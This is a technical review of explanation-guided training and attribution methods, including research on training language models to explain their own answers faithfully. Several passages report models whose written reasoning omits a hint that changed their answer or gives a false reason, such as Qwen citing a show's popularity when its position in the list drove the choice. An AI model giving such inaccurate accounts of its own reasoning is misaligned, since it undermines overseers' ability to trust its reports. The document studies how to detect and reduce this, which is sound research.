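The attribution penalties acted on raw gradients during training. Afterwards, maps from raw gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients all concentrated more on the garment, while occlusion, LIME and SHAP maps improved less, and less consistently. The networks may have flattened their slopes while still using the shortcut, which would partly explain this pattern. But Integrated Gradients can detect a saturated feature, and its maps also improved, so flat regions are probably not the whole explanation.

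With the most predictive backgrounds, sufficiency made ResNet18 more accurate and more reliant on the garment, but all six attribution methods became less faithful according to a deletion test. A high deletion score does not show that a network uses the right features, because a faithful map can highlight a shortcut.

The transformer started from a higher accuracy and had less to gain, but the pattern was the same. The penalties may have been too weak, since the invariance loss was sometimes a hundred times smaller than the task loss, especially for the transformer, and Ross and colleagues recommend balancing the two. Dembinsky and colleagues reply that even small values of λ changed the maps and that larger ones added little.

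### Earlier doubts from chest X-rays

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) found in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* that better saliency maps did not always come with better predictions. In one experiment, networks had to detect enlarged hearts, and most of the sick patients in the training data came from one X-ray collection and most of the healthy ones from another. In a second experiment, the direction from which the X-ray was taken was similarly correlated with pneumonia in the training data. The test data reversed both relationships.

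The table shows how often a sick patient received a higher output than a healthy one (AUC, where 0.5 is chance), and how well raw gradient maps overlapped with the relevant region. GradMask penalises gradients of the difference between two logits at pixels outside that region. ActDiff penalises differences between the network's internal activations for the original image and for a copy in which the pixels outside the region are shuffled.

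| Training | Collection: AUC | Collection: overlap | Direction: AUC | Direction: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Penalty of Ross and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Only pictures with the outside shuffled | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |

In the pneumonia experiment, GradMask had the best maps but its predictions were no better than chance, while ActDiff had the best predictions but worse maps than standard training. Training only on shuffled pictures improved predictions in both experiments without improving the raw gradient maps, though its results varied a lot between runs. On artificial images with a separate marker as the shortcut, maps and predictions had improved together.

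Viviano and colleagues suggest that filters learned inside the annotated region can respond to similar patterns outside it. The region can also contain the shortcut, because X-rays taken from different directions also differ in the lungs. When there was no shortcut to remove, using the annotations lowered the AUC for pneumonia from 0.76 with standard training to 0.60 with ActDiff and 0.50 with training on shuffled pictures.

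### Studies that report gains

Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, agree that slope penalties rarely beat ordinary training, at least on small datasets. They blame unreliable attributions and the joint loss, whose two terms can pull the weights in opposite directions. Their method alternates between training the network on the labels and adjusting only an added layer. The second step makes the network's internal features for the full image resemble those for the marked region alone.

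The networks were tested on new pictures that follow the same rule, to check what they had learned. Networks trained on 50 pictures of triangles pointing up or down had to judge the direction of pentagons cut from such triangles. Average accuracy over 30 networks was 71% with labels alone, 60% with the slope penalty and 83% with feature matching. But in another task, with 1,000 training pictures and one class nine times as common as the other, feature matching did no better than labels alone.

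Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Not to Learn*, penalise removal effects instead of slopes. They divide a picture into 50 regions and search for a small set S with a high value of

F(S) = P_y(S alone) + 1 − P_y(picture without S)

If the most influential region lies outside the object, the training loss includes that region's value of F. Later regions outside the object add to the loss if they raise F further. The search runs only every tenth step. Training treats the chosen regions as fixed, so it needs no gradients of gradients. Flattening the network's slope does not lower this loss, because the loss depends on the network's outputs for masked pictures.

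Chen and colleagues also trained networks that used the object masks only to change the background, to find out whether the attributions add anything beyond the masks. The table shows accuracy on ordinary test pictures.

| Dataset and network | Standard | Slope penalty | Subset constraint | Random background removal | Objects on random backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency-Bench, CLIP | 61.6% | 62.5% | 65.4% | 64.4% | 64.8% |
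| Saliency-Bench, ViT | 53.8% | 53.6% | 58.1% | 57.5% | 58.8% |
| Saliency-Bench, ResNet-101 | 41.2% | 55.7% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 55.9% |
| ImageNet-S, CLIP | 79.1% | 79.6% | 79.8% | 80.1% | 80.6% |
| ImageNet-S, ViT | 79.1% | 79.2% | 79.4% | 76.9% | 74.9% |
| ImageNet-S, ResNet-101 | 70.3% | 71.0% | 73.1% | 70.8% | 69.1% |

On Saliency-Bench, changing the background accounts for most or all of the gain. The large improvement for ResNet-101 is nearly the same for every method, which suggests that standard training went badly there. On ImageNet-S, the subset constraint clearly helped ResNet-101, while changed backgrounds harmed the ViT. The subset constraint also raised a phone-operating AI agent's share of correct clicks from 84.6% to 89.2%. These figures would fit a test of 65 tasks, in which case the gain is three more correct clicks from a single training run.

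Attributions can also be used to make the training task harder. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, search for the regions that a network depends on most, weaken them, and train on the altered pictures with the original labels. They want the network to learn other evidence for the class too. CLIP's accuracy rose from 71.4% to 77.1% on ImageNet and from 31.6% to 49.7% on drawings and other renditions. ResNet-101 gained nothing on ImageNet and 1.6 points on renditions.

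Most of CLIP's gain in accuracy on renditions came when the researchers changed the filler for the masked regions. Masks chosen by Grad-CAM left accuracy at 31.7%, and masks from the search raised it to 34.8%. It reached 49.7% when the filler was a blend of blur, coarse structure and average colour. The ablation did not test random masks with this filler, so it doesn't show how much the attributions contributed to the final accuracy.

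For text, the target can come from a language model. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) gives Llama-3-8B a customer's message and a list of possible labels, then scores the words by random masking and regression, much as LIME does. The method averages these scores with other scores, or takes the highest, and trains a small classifier, RoBERTa, to match the result with its Integrated Gradients scores. The classifier's accuracy rose from 92.6% to 93.5% on a set of banking questions, and from 70.3% to 85.0% on questions with misleading keywords inserted.

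The second result is less independent than it looks, because the researchers used their own attribution method to choose which classes' keywords to insert. Training on targets from an earlier RoBERTa's Integrated Gradients, without a large language model, already reached 77.9%. With five training examples per class, these targets gave the highest accuracy on the banking questions, 79.1% compared with 78.6% for the combined targets. Some of the gain therefore does not depend on knowledge from the language model.

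### What the successful designs have in common

The more successful designs mostly train the network on altered pictures or constrain its response to them. This directly affects how the network responds when a feature is missing, whereas a slope penalty only constrains its response to tiny changes. A slope penalty can work when the annotation marks exactly where a known shortcut lies, as in Decoy MNIST. In the DFKI study and the X-ray experiments, the annotators instead marked the relevant region, and the penalty covered everything else.

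Training on altered pictures helps only if the alteration separates the shortcut from the evidence. Cutting a garment out of its background removes a coloured square in the background, but not a tint that also covers the garment. Even when the alteration removes the shortcut, training for sufficiency does not prevent the network from using it, because the network can rely on the square when it is present and on the garment otherwise, and still do well on both kinds of training picture. The uncertainty objective, which trains the network to be unsure when the object is covered, should prevent this, but the network may learn to recognise the cover and become unsure only when it sees one. Placing objects on random backgrounds breaks the link between background and label, but it can also remove useful context, which may be why it harmed the ViT's performance on ImageNet-S.

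The studies also differ in their test data. Dembinsky et al. and Viviano et al. knew the shortcut and broke its link with the label in the test data, while several of the favourable studies measured accuracy on ordinary pictures, where a shortcut may still help. A developer who has object masks should therefore compare an attribution penalty with background changes that use the same masks, testing both on pictures where the suspected shortcut no longer predicts the label.

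## Models trained on attribution scores as labels

Researchers can compute attribution scores for a network and train a model to produce them. Explanation-guided learning instead changes the network to fit a person's annotations. Researchers first trained models on attribution scores to save computation. More recently, they have done so to teach language models to explain their own answers, so errors in the scores can become errors in the explanations users receive.

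### Networks that predict an attribution in one pass

Occlusion runs the network once for every part of each input it explains. *CXPlain* (Schwab and Karlen, 2019) does most of this computation in advance. It computes occlusion scores for a set of training examples and trains a second network, the explainer, to predict those scores from the input. Labeling N examples with p parts each takes N(p + 1) runs of the original network, so 10,000 images with 196 patches each take 1.97 million runs. After training, each explanation takes one run of the explainer.

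The label for part i is the rise in the network's error when zeros or an average value replace that part, divided by the total rise for all parts:

ω_i = Δε_i / Σ_j Δε_j

If removing three parts of the input one at a time raises the error by 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, their labels are their shares of the total increase, or 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Schwab and Karlen treat these shares as probabilities, which works only if no removal lowers the error.

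Schwab and Karlen tested their explainer, CXPlain, on a network that tells gorillas from zebras. In 100 photographs, they masked the 30% of pixels that each method ranked highest. Masking CXPlain's choices lowered the network's confidence the most, followed by LIME's. But masking also produced the labels CXPlain learned from, so the test partly measures how well it learned them. They also trained several explainers on random resamples of the data and used disagreement among them as a warning of unreliable scores. The disagreement correlated with errors in the ranking, but it can't reveal a fault in the labels, because all the explainers learned from labels with the same fault.

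Shapley values require too much computation to calculate for a whole training set. *FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) trains an explainer without them. Let u(S) again be the output when only the parts in S are present. Each training step works as follows.

1. Pick a training input and a class, and let the explainer predict a score φ_i for each of the d parts.
2. Compare the sum of the scores with the total that completeness requires, and divide the difference equally among the parts.
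3. Pick a random set S, run the model with only those parts, and adjust the explainer to reduce (u(S) − u(∅) − Σ_{i∈S} φ_i)².

As in KernelSHAP, the procedure picks very small and very large sets most often. A sufficiently flexible explainer that minimises the average error outputs exact Shapley values. For the capped sum with two inputs, the procedure only picks {a} or {b}, and the output is 1 for both. The third step alone would make both scores 1, but the second step makes them add up to 1, so each ends up at ½. Jethani and colleagues left out the second step in their experiments with photographs, so the guarantee of exact Shapley values does not cover those results.

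KernelSHAP took about 18 hours to explain 1,000 photographs from ten ImageNet classes. FastSHAP took about two seconds, after nearly two and a half hours of training, so its total time is shorter for more than about 135 images. FastSHAP also did better than CXPlain on deletion and insertion tests, although these tests used a network trained on masked images, much like the one that supplied FastSHAP's values of u(S).

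Researchers still use this approach when each run of a model takes a lot of computation. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) presents FastSHAP as a way to avoid the thousands of runs per input that an accurate KernelSHAP estimate can take for vision-language models. *GRAIL* (2026) trains fast explainers for time series and reports a trade-off between speed and faithfulness. One of its networks treated all positions in a series alike and learned to predict only the average label until it also received the position as an input.

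*OperatorSHAP* (2026) presents an explainer for networks that predict how a physical state, such as a distribution of heat, changes over time. For the heat equation, an exact formula gives the correct scores, and the explainer's scores matched it except for a spike at the location of the prediction. The spike accurately reflects the network being explained, which passes the starting value at that location directly to its output.

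For language models, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, use a much simpler explainer called AT2. It scores a word or sentence s by a weighted sum of the attention it receives:

score of s = Σ_h θ_h · (attention that head h pays to s)

Training AT2 fits one coefficient θ_h per attention head by predicting the effects of random deletions. With 2,000 examples and 32 deletions each, this takes about 64,000 runs. ContextCite, the earlier method from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, takes at least 32 runs for each new statement, so AT2 uses less total compute after about 2,000 statements. Once trained, AT2 scores a statement in less than half the time of one run.

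AT2 predicted the effects of deletions about as well as sums fitted separately to each example using many deletions, even for Phi-3.5-mini, where a plain average of the attention weights did poorly. Attention weights can therefore predict the effects of deletions well once training has found the heads that matter, which qualifies the usual objection to reading them as explanations.

### Teaching a model to name the most influential word

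In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) trained language models to explain their own predictions instead of using a separate explainer. The study used two sizes of Tulu-2, a model built on Llama 2, and three tasks: judging the sentiment of tweets, deciding whether one sentence implies another, and assigning headlines to topics.

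Each word of the text was replaced in turn with "[REDACTED]", and the label was the word whose replacement most reduced the probability of the model's own answer. For "I hate waking up early", this might be "hate". Models were trained to explain their answers in one of three styles: naming the word, repeating the text with the word redacted, or repeating the text with the word replaced so that the answer changes. For the third style, Tulu-2 itself generated the replacement. Each training run used 50,000 such explanations, plus 10,000 examples from the model's original training that were meant to preserve its other abilities.

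Doi and colleagues count an explanation as faithful if the model's answer changes when the text is edited according to the explanation. The table shows the share of faithful explanations before and after training.

| Model and task | Naming the word | Redacting it | Changing the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, tweets | 0.120 → 0.300 | 0.102 → 0.271 | 0.173 → 0.241 |
| 7B, implication | 0.199 → 0.457 | 0.244 → 0.355 | 0.076 → 0.170 |
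| 7B, headlines | 0.248 → 0.199 | 0.237 → 0.323 | 0.087 → 0.249 |
| 13B, tweets | 0.140 → 0.255 | 0.110 → 0.204 | 0.303 → 0.595 |
| 13B, implication | 0.177 → 0.299 | 0.317 → 0.306 | 0.243 → 0.192 |
| 13B, headlines | 0.185 → 0.281 | 0.149 → 0.265 | 0.049 → 0.417 |

Training on the correct answers to the tasks, without explanations, mostly brought little or no gain, so the improvement came from the explanations.

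The share of faithful explanations fell in three of the 18 settings, but two of these declines are doubtful because the share excludes explanations in the wrong format, which the untrained models often produced. When the 13B model had to change the text on the implication task, 536 of about 5,000 explanations counted before training, compared with 4,874 after. The number of faithful explanations therefore rose from about 130 to about 940, although their share fell. The number also rose while the share fell for the 13B model's redactions on that task.

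The third decline, for the 7B model naming words in headlines, remains under this count. That model's accuracy on the headline task itself also fell, from 75% to 53%, although Doi and colleagues describe the models as keeping their performance. The labels recorded which words mattered to the model before training, so some of them probably no longer applied after training.

The labels themselves passed the faithfulness check only about a third of the time. On a sample of tweets, they scored 0.342 for the 7B model and 0.304 for the 13B model, compared with 0.124 and 0.134 for the words the models chose themselves. The labels' low scores mostly reflect the limits of naming one word. There are only two possible answers, so if the redaction that most lowers the probability of the model's answer does not reverse it, redacting any other single word will not either. A score of about one third is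 therefore close to the best that any one-word explanation could achieve on these tweets, and the trained 7B model's 0.300 is not far below it.

For the other two thirds, a more accurate explanation would be that no single word determined the answer. The training data contain no explanations of this kind, so the model learns to name a word every time.

Some of the improvement carried over to new settings. The 13B model trained to name words in tweets improved by 0.072 on the implication task and 0.044 on headlines. Training in the other two styles did not reliably help on new tasks. When models trained on single words could name any number of words, faithfulness on tweets rose from 0.216 to 0.451 for the 7B model and from 0.234 to 0.435 for the 13B model.

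Doi and colleagues also report that training in one style improved the others. But after the 13B model was trained to name words in tweets, only 175 of its 5,000 redactions followed the required format, down from 1,291. Those 175 may come from unusually easy tweets.

### Explanations that depend on the same words as the answer

Naming words only suits short explanations. To train models on ordinary prose, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, compute two attributions over the words of a multiple-choice question. One measures how much each word contributed to the model's answer and the other how much it contributed to the explanation the model then wrote. Their score is the rank correlation between the two. For m words without ties, it is

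1 − 6·Σ_i D_i² / (m(m² − 1))

where D_i is the difference between word i's two ranks. If four words have the same order in both attributions except that the top two swap places, the sum is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

The training data come from Llama models with 8 and 3 billion parameters. For each question, the model answers once and writes five explanations. The explanations with the highest and lowest correlations form a preference pair. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then trains the model to make the better explanation more likely relative to the worse one. Admoni and colleagues ran this separately with LIME and with Integrated Gradients. The table gives average correlations on ECQA, a set of common-sense questions.

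| Model and attribution method | No training | Trained model explains the untrained model's answers | Trained model answers and explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, LIME | 0.182 | 0.202 | 0.206 |
| 8B, Integrated Gradients | 0.425 | 0.427 | 0.437 |
| 3B, LIME | 0.225 | 0.227 | 0.247 |
| 3B, Integrated Gradients | 0.367 | 0.372 | 0.419 |

The gains are consistent but small. Admoni and colleagues report a 57% improvement for the worst of the five explanations, but that is a rise only from 0.050 to 0.079. The middle column matters most to someone who wants explanations of an existing model, and almost nothing changed in three of its four rows. Much of the gain in those rows therefore depends on also using the trained model to produce the answers. On Qwen2.5-7B, a model from another developer, the worst explanations improved only from 0.1083 to 0.1087, and the median fell from 0.242 to 0.232.

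Training required both the better and the worse explanation in each pair. When Admoni and colleagues trained the 8B model only to imitate the better explanations, the average correlation with LIME fell from 0.182 to 0.107.

The gains carried over to other sets of questions. After training on easy science questions, the 8B model's correlation rose from 0.195 to 0.217 on common-sense questions from another dataset and from 0.118 to 0.133 on harder science questions. The gains did not carry over to another attribution method. After training with Integrated Gradients on ECQA, the correlation measured with LIME stayed at 0.177 for the 8B model and fell from 0.194 to 0.192 for the 3B model.

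A high correlation also does not show that the explanation is true. The second attribution measures which words of the question made the explanation likely, not how the explanation describes them. For example, an explanation can depend on a word as strongly as the answer did, even if it describes that word as irrelevant.

### Citations rewarded by deleting text

With citations, the claim is easier to check. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, trained a language model that answers questions about long documents and cites numbered sentences after each statement. Let C be the document, E the cited sentences and r the statement. A citation earns a high reward if deleting the cited sentences makes the statement much less likely and keeping only those sentences preserves it. The reward is the sum of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, computed from log probabilities and with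 the sign of sufficiency reversed. P(r | C) cancels in this sum, which leaves

reward = log P(r | E alone) − log P(r | C without E)

If a statement has a probability of 0.1 without the cited sentences and 0.4 with only those sentences, the reward is log 4, or about 1.39.

The model writes up to ten different citations for each statement, and the procedure keeps the one with the highest reward. One can use that citation directly or train the model to prefer it to the original. Chuang and colleagues trained LongCite-8B, a model already trained to cite, in this way on 2,000 documents. They used SimPO, a variant of DPO that takes less memory. On five sets of questions, GPT-4o judged whether the cited sentences supported each statement and whether the citation included irrelevant ones. The combined score, out of 100, rose from 73.8 to 77.5 with selection alone, 77.9 with training alone and 79.1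 with both.

The reward barely penalizes unnecessary length, because adding irrelevant sentences to a citation hardly changes either probability. Citing the whole document would usually earn a very high reward. Chuang and colleagues therefore limited the length of citations during selection. The selected citations were still slightly longer than the originals, and a model trained on them learned to write longer citations. On one set of questions, its average citation grew from 84 to 153 tokens and its score fell from 64.1 to 60.5. When the researchers padded shorter originals with random nearby sentences, so that length no longer indicated which citation was better, the score rose to 71.5. With 8,000 examples instead of 2,000, citations grew to 195 tokens despite the padding, and the score fell back to 64.4.

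Chuang and colleagues also replaced LongCite's annotations with labels from ContextCite, an attribution method. A Llama model trained on 11,000 of these examples scored 65.7, close to the 64.3 that ContextCite reached with 32 runs per statement. Training on the reward raised the model's score to 69.9, and selection raised it to 71.5, above the 68.9 that ContextCite reached with 256 runs. Training on the reward could improve on ContextCite because it tested complete citations instead of copying ContextCite's estimated scores. Training on the labels also lowered the quality of the answers from 71.7 to 64.6, which Chuang and colleagues attribute to the lack of general instruction data in the training mix.

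### What a model inherits from its labels

Labels can be inaccurate without misleading the model that learns from them. Suppose a feature's true score is ½, but each label is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A prediction q then has an expected squared error of

½·q² + ½·(1 − q)² = (q − ½)² + ¼

which is lowest at q = ½. Covert, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Amortization*, prove the general version: random errors in the labels slow down learning, but a systematic error becomes part of what the model learns.

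In the capped sum, for example, adding the two inputs in one random order gives input *a* a score of either 1 or 0, and a model trained on many such labels learns their average, the Shapley value of ½. Occlusion gives *a* a score of 0 every time, so a model trained on occlusion labels learns 0 no matter how much data it has.

Experiments on photographs matched the theory. Covert and colleagues trained an explainer on rough KernelSHAP estimates. It was far more accurate than its labels and about as accurate as estimates made with ten or more times as many runs. Training on labels from an estimator with a known systematic error gave poor results.

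The choice of baseline systematically affects attribution scores. Jethani and colleagues trained FastSHAP on data from a bank's marketing campaign with three ways of removing a feature: fixed average values, values from other customers, and a model trained to make predictions with features missing. The explainer was accurate for all three, so its accuracy doesn't show which way of removing features is appropriate. An explainer trained with the third will also learn to assign importance to features that the model ignores but that are correlated with ones it uses.

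In the language-model studies, Doi and colleagues use "[REDACTED]" as the baseline, and Admoni and colleagues use a padding token for LIME. Doi and colleagues at least told the model that texts might contain redacted words. If a model reacts to the baseline itself, training on the scores teaches it to present that reaction as the reason for its answer.

Redundant inputs cause larger errors. In the capped sum, removing either input leaves the error unchanged, so CXPlain's formula divides 0 by 0. If there were a third input and removing it raised the error by only 0.01, it would get a share of 1. Doi and colleagues' labels have a similar weakness. In "I hate this awful rain", redacting either "hate" or "awful" might lower the probability of "negative" by only 0.001, because the other word remains. If redacting "rain" lowers it by 0.01, "rain" becomes the label.

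SelfCite's reward avoids this when the model proposes the right citation, because the reward is computed by removing all the cited sentences together. If two sentences state the same fact, citing one gives a reward near 0, while citing both gives a high reward. Training therefore encourages the model to cite every copy, even though a reader needs only one to check the statement.

A model trained on these labels also learns the attribution method's notion of relevance. Admoni and colleagues compared how LIME and Integrated Gradients ranked the same five explanations for each of 10,880 questions. The two methods ranked the same explanation first for about 20% of the questions, and their top three overlapped by about 60%. Two random rankings of five items would give the same figures, although Admoni and colleagues call this moderate agreement. A preference pair from one method is therefore of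 little or no use for predicting which explanation the other would rank higher, which explains why the gains did not transfer. Noise in the estimates may account for some of the disagreement.

They argue that the training did not exploit quirks of one method, because the cosine similarity between the attributions also improved, by up to 93%, although training used only the rank correlation. That 93% is a rise from about 0.011 to 0.021. Cosine similarity also compares the same two attributions as the rank correlation, so a quirk of the method that computed them would affect both measures. Measuring with a different attribution method is a more independent test, and the gains disappeared in that test. SelfCite's improvement held up under a different kind of test, in which GPT-4o read the cited sentences and nothing was deleted. But GPT-4o judged whether the sentences support the statement,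 not whether they led the model to make it.

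## Language models trained to predict what an edit to the input would change

Training on attribution scores means also training on the errors of the method that computed them. Researchers can avoid this by removing or rewriting part of the input, running the model again, and training on whether the answer changed. The edit may be the same as in occlusion, but the label is an observed result rather than a score, and it holds only for that edit.

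### A hint whose effect can be checked

Most of these studies insert a suggested answer into a multiple-choice question. Researchers ask a language model the question, then ask it again with a line such as "Hint: B" at the end. If the model answers C without the hint and B with it, the hint changed the answer. If it answers B both times, removing the hint would not change the answer, although the hint may have made the model more confident.

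This set-up largely avoids the baseline problem, because a question without a hint is an ordinary input and needs no filler. Models without special training almost never mention the hint when asked why they gave their answer, which shows how unreliable a language model's own account can be.

### Qwen and Llama explain themselves and each other

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) used hints to test for privileged access, the hypothesis that a model trained to explain itself does so more accurately than another model trained to explain it. The models to be explained, or targets, were Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which each have about eight billion parameters. For each target, they trained a copy of Qwen and a copy of Llama on the same 12,642 examples. The target did not change, so a "self-explanation" here is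 a retrained copy's description of the original.

The explainer's input includes the question and the hint but not the target's answer. It predicts whether removing the hint would change the target's answer, and which answer the target would give without it. The table shows the results on 1,395 test questions. The middle column is an F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms.

| Target | Explainer | Both parts right | Change or no change (F1) | Answer without the hint right |
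|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 83.4% | 87.0 | 90.6% |
| Qwen | Llama | 58.1% | 70.5 | 71.6% |
| Llama | Llama | 63.8% | 74.2 | 75.3% |
| Llama | Qwen | 56.7% | 71.3 | 67.8% |

Without training, Qwen got both parts right for 8.9% of the questions about itself and Llama for 8.1%. After training, each model explained itself better than the other model explained it, as hypothesized. But Llama's lead over Qwen in predicting whether Llama's answer would change was only about three points.

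An earlier version of the paper had the opposite result for Llama. Qwen got both parts right on 33.1% of the questions about Llama, while Llama itself did so on only 18.2%. Li and colleagues still saw a form of privileged access, because each explainer did better on itself than on the other model. But that comparison uses the same explainer on two different targets, and one target may be easier to predict. They also suggested that an explainer's greater capability can outweigh the benefit of privileged access. That may be true, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, since a defender can attribute any loss to capability. The February 2026 results are better evidence because they support the hypothesis when the target stays the same.

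### What a model can learn by answering the question again

The advantage in the table may be because a model can predict what it would answer without the hint by simply ignoring the hint and answering the question, while another model has to learn where the target's answers differ from its own.

The same trick helps predict whether the answer would change, but how much it helps depends on the target model. Li and colleagues gave the two target models different hints to get enough cases of both outcomes. Qwen's hint was "The answer is B", and Llama's was "The answer to the previous, unrelated question was B". Removing the hint changed Qwen's answer on 67% of the test questions and Llama's on 37%.

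A hint that names one of four options at random differs from the model's usual answer about 75% of the time. Qwen therefore followed nearly nine in ten of the hints that differed from its usual answer, and Llama followed about half. A rule that predicts a change whenever the hint differs from the usual answer would be right for about 92% of the questions about Qwen. For Llama it would be right for only 62%, which is no better than always predicting "no change". This fits Qwen's large lead in explaining itself and Llama's small one.

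Two other tasks in the paper suggest that the advantage depends less on inspecting a particular inner state than the term "privileged access" implies. In one, the models predicted the outcome of activation patching. Qwen predicted 64.0% of its own outcomes exactly, and Llama predicted 54.1% of Qwen's. Llama predicted 48.6% of its own outcomes, and Qwen predicted 41.7% of Llama's. When Li and colleagues withheld the patched activation, Qwen still predicted 59.9% of its own outcomes and Llama 45.2% of its own. Each still did better than the other model, which was given the activation. At least half of each lead therefore seems to come from familiarity with how the model answers such prompts.

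In the other task, explainers described what kinds of text activate a given direction in the hidden layers of Llama-3.1-8B. That model scored 76.2 out of 100 when explaining itself, while its predecessor, Llama-3-8B, scored 77.0 and Qwen scored 70.3. Llama-3-8B has very similar activations to the target and can apparently explain it as well as the target can, so at least on this task the advantage comes from similar representations.

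### Reasoning that lets a reader predict the answer

Anyone who has the model can rerun it without the hint, so a correct prediction is of little use in itself. It would be more useful if the reasoning a model writes before answering showed what the answer depended on. Hase and Potts (2026) train this reasoning directly in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*.

1. Run the model on a question with the hint and without it.
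2. Show another language model, the simulator, the question with the hint, the reasoning and the answer. Let it predict the answer without the hint.
3. If the prediction is wrong, have the original model rewrite its reasoning, for instance to admit that the hint influenced it. Allow up to ten attempts to find a version that leads the simulator to the right prediction.
4. Train the model to make helpful reasoning more likely and misleading reasoning less likely, then repeat for up to six rounds.

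The method does not discourage the model from following hints. It rewards reasoning that mentions a hint's influence when there was one and does not invent an influence when there was none. The score combines both:

√(share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers left alone)

A simulator that always predicts an influence identifies every influenced answer but no uninfluenced ones, so it scores √(1 × 0) = 0. A simulator that correctly identifies 50% of the influenced answers and 98% of the uninfluenced ones scores √(0.5 × 0.98) = 0.70.

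For gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, training raised this score by 35 points on a 100-point scale. Hase and Potts also tried more varied edits, such as replacing "most" with "least" in a question or asking about a different substance. On these, the simulator's accuracy rose by only two points. This test was harder because the researchers kept only edits for which the model and the simulator disagreed about the correct answer, so the simulator could not rely on its own knowledge of the subject.

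The improvement also did not extend to hints against an option instead of for one. The model had probably learned to acknowledge a familiar kind of influence more than to report whatever its answer depended on. The rewriting step encourages this because it supplies examples in which the model names the hint.

### Edits that matter in real conversations

When researchers use hints, they choose both the cause and the effect in advance. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) developed CHIVE, a procedure that searches for both in ordinary use, mainly in prompts people had sent to chatbots.

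1. Run the target model many times on each prompt: 30 times for test data and ten times for training data.
2. Let an investigator, usually the language model Claude Opus 4.6, pick out unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of the responses.
3. Let the investigator test possible causes by editing the prompt, usually between 5 and 15 times, and running the target again after each edit.
4. Let a judge, also a language model, rate how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

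In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B had to explain a short program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the parameters to a and b, leaving the arithmetic unchanged, Gemma made this error in only one of 30 responses. The original names had apparently caused the error.

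Another case shows why a model's own reasoning is not enough to explain its choices. Qwen3-8B was asked to choose two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always chose *Phineas and Ferb*, and its reasoning cited the show's popularity. But the show was first on the list, and when the investigator moved it to the end, Qwen chose it in only four of 30 responses.

Karvonen and colleagues turn each experiment into a yes/no question about whether the edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They label it "yes" if the rate moved by at least 50 points and "no" if it moved by at most 15, and they leave out results in between because those could be due to chance. The "no" cases are nontrivial because the investigator considered those edits promising enough to try.

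The labels come from rerunning the target on the edited inputs, so they do not depend on whether the investigator understood the behaviour. A weak investigator just finds less interesting edits. Some errors remain possible because a language model decides whether each response contains the behaviour. The API calls for 28,330 training investigations by Opus cost about $26,000.

### Predicting outcomes and explaining them

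Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 of these questions. They also trained a much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, on about 40,000 questions from investigations it had carried out on itself, so it could not have been learning only from a stronger investigator.

The researchers then tested the models on two kinds of hints, which training had not targeted. In the first, a user asked whether the writer of an online post had behaved badly and added an opinion. The second used exam questions with cues such as a professor's supposed view. The table shows how often each model predicted that removing the hint would change the answer. Ideally this would be 100% when removing it did change the answer and 0% when it did not.

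| Predictor | Opinion mattered | Opinion did not matter | Exam hint mattered | Exam hint did not matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 82% | 9% | 83% | 53% |
| Opus, about Qwen3-8B | 67% | 12% | 75% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5-397B before training | 0% | 0% | 19% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B after training | 11% | 0% | 45% | 1% |
| Opus, about Qwen3.5-397B | 32% | 3% | 62% | 3% |

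Before training, the small model predicted a change almost every time, while the large one almost never did. Both improved with training, but the large model still missed most of the hints that changed the answer. For comparison, Opus 4.8 read the same conversations without training on either target. On exam questions, the correctness of the answer gave it a useful clue, because a model is more likely to give the same answer without the hint if that answer is correct.

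The trained models also improved on new CHIVE investigations, including some based on simulated conversations that an automated tester had designed to bring out misconduct. The researchers measured how often a model gave a higher probability to an edit that mattered than to one that did not. Both trained models came within 0.03 of Opus on every test set.

Training on the investigator's written explanations worked less well. When asked why it had given its answer, the large model correctly said whether the hint had affected it 68% of the time, up from 59%. The small model did not improve. On the opinion questions, the small model cited the user's opinion as a cause in 1% of cases before training. After training, it did so in 84% of the cases where the opinion had affected its answer and 82% of those where it had not. It had learned to name a likely cause without checking whether that cause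 had affected its answer.

Karvonen and colleagues also gave the explanations to other language models and had them predict the effects of edits. The explanations helped weak models, but strong models were less accurate with them than with the conversation alone, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. Part of the difficulty may come from the labels. Unlike a measured outcome, an explanation is the investigator's interpretation of several measurements and can be incomplete or partly wrong.

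### Why the studies disagree about privileged access

Karvonen and colleagues tested for privileged access with the same pair of models as Li and colleagues. They trained both Qwen and Llama on 23,944 questions about Qwen, and again on the same number about Llama. The model trained on questions about itself did no better than the other model in either case. They add that *Looking Inward* (2024), by Felix Binder and colleagues, found no such advantage on hints with GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B.

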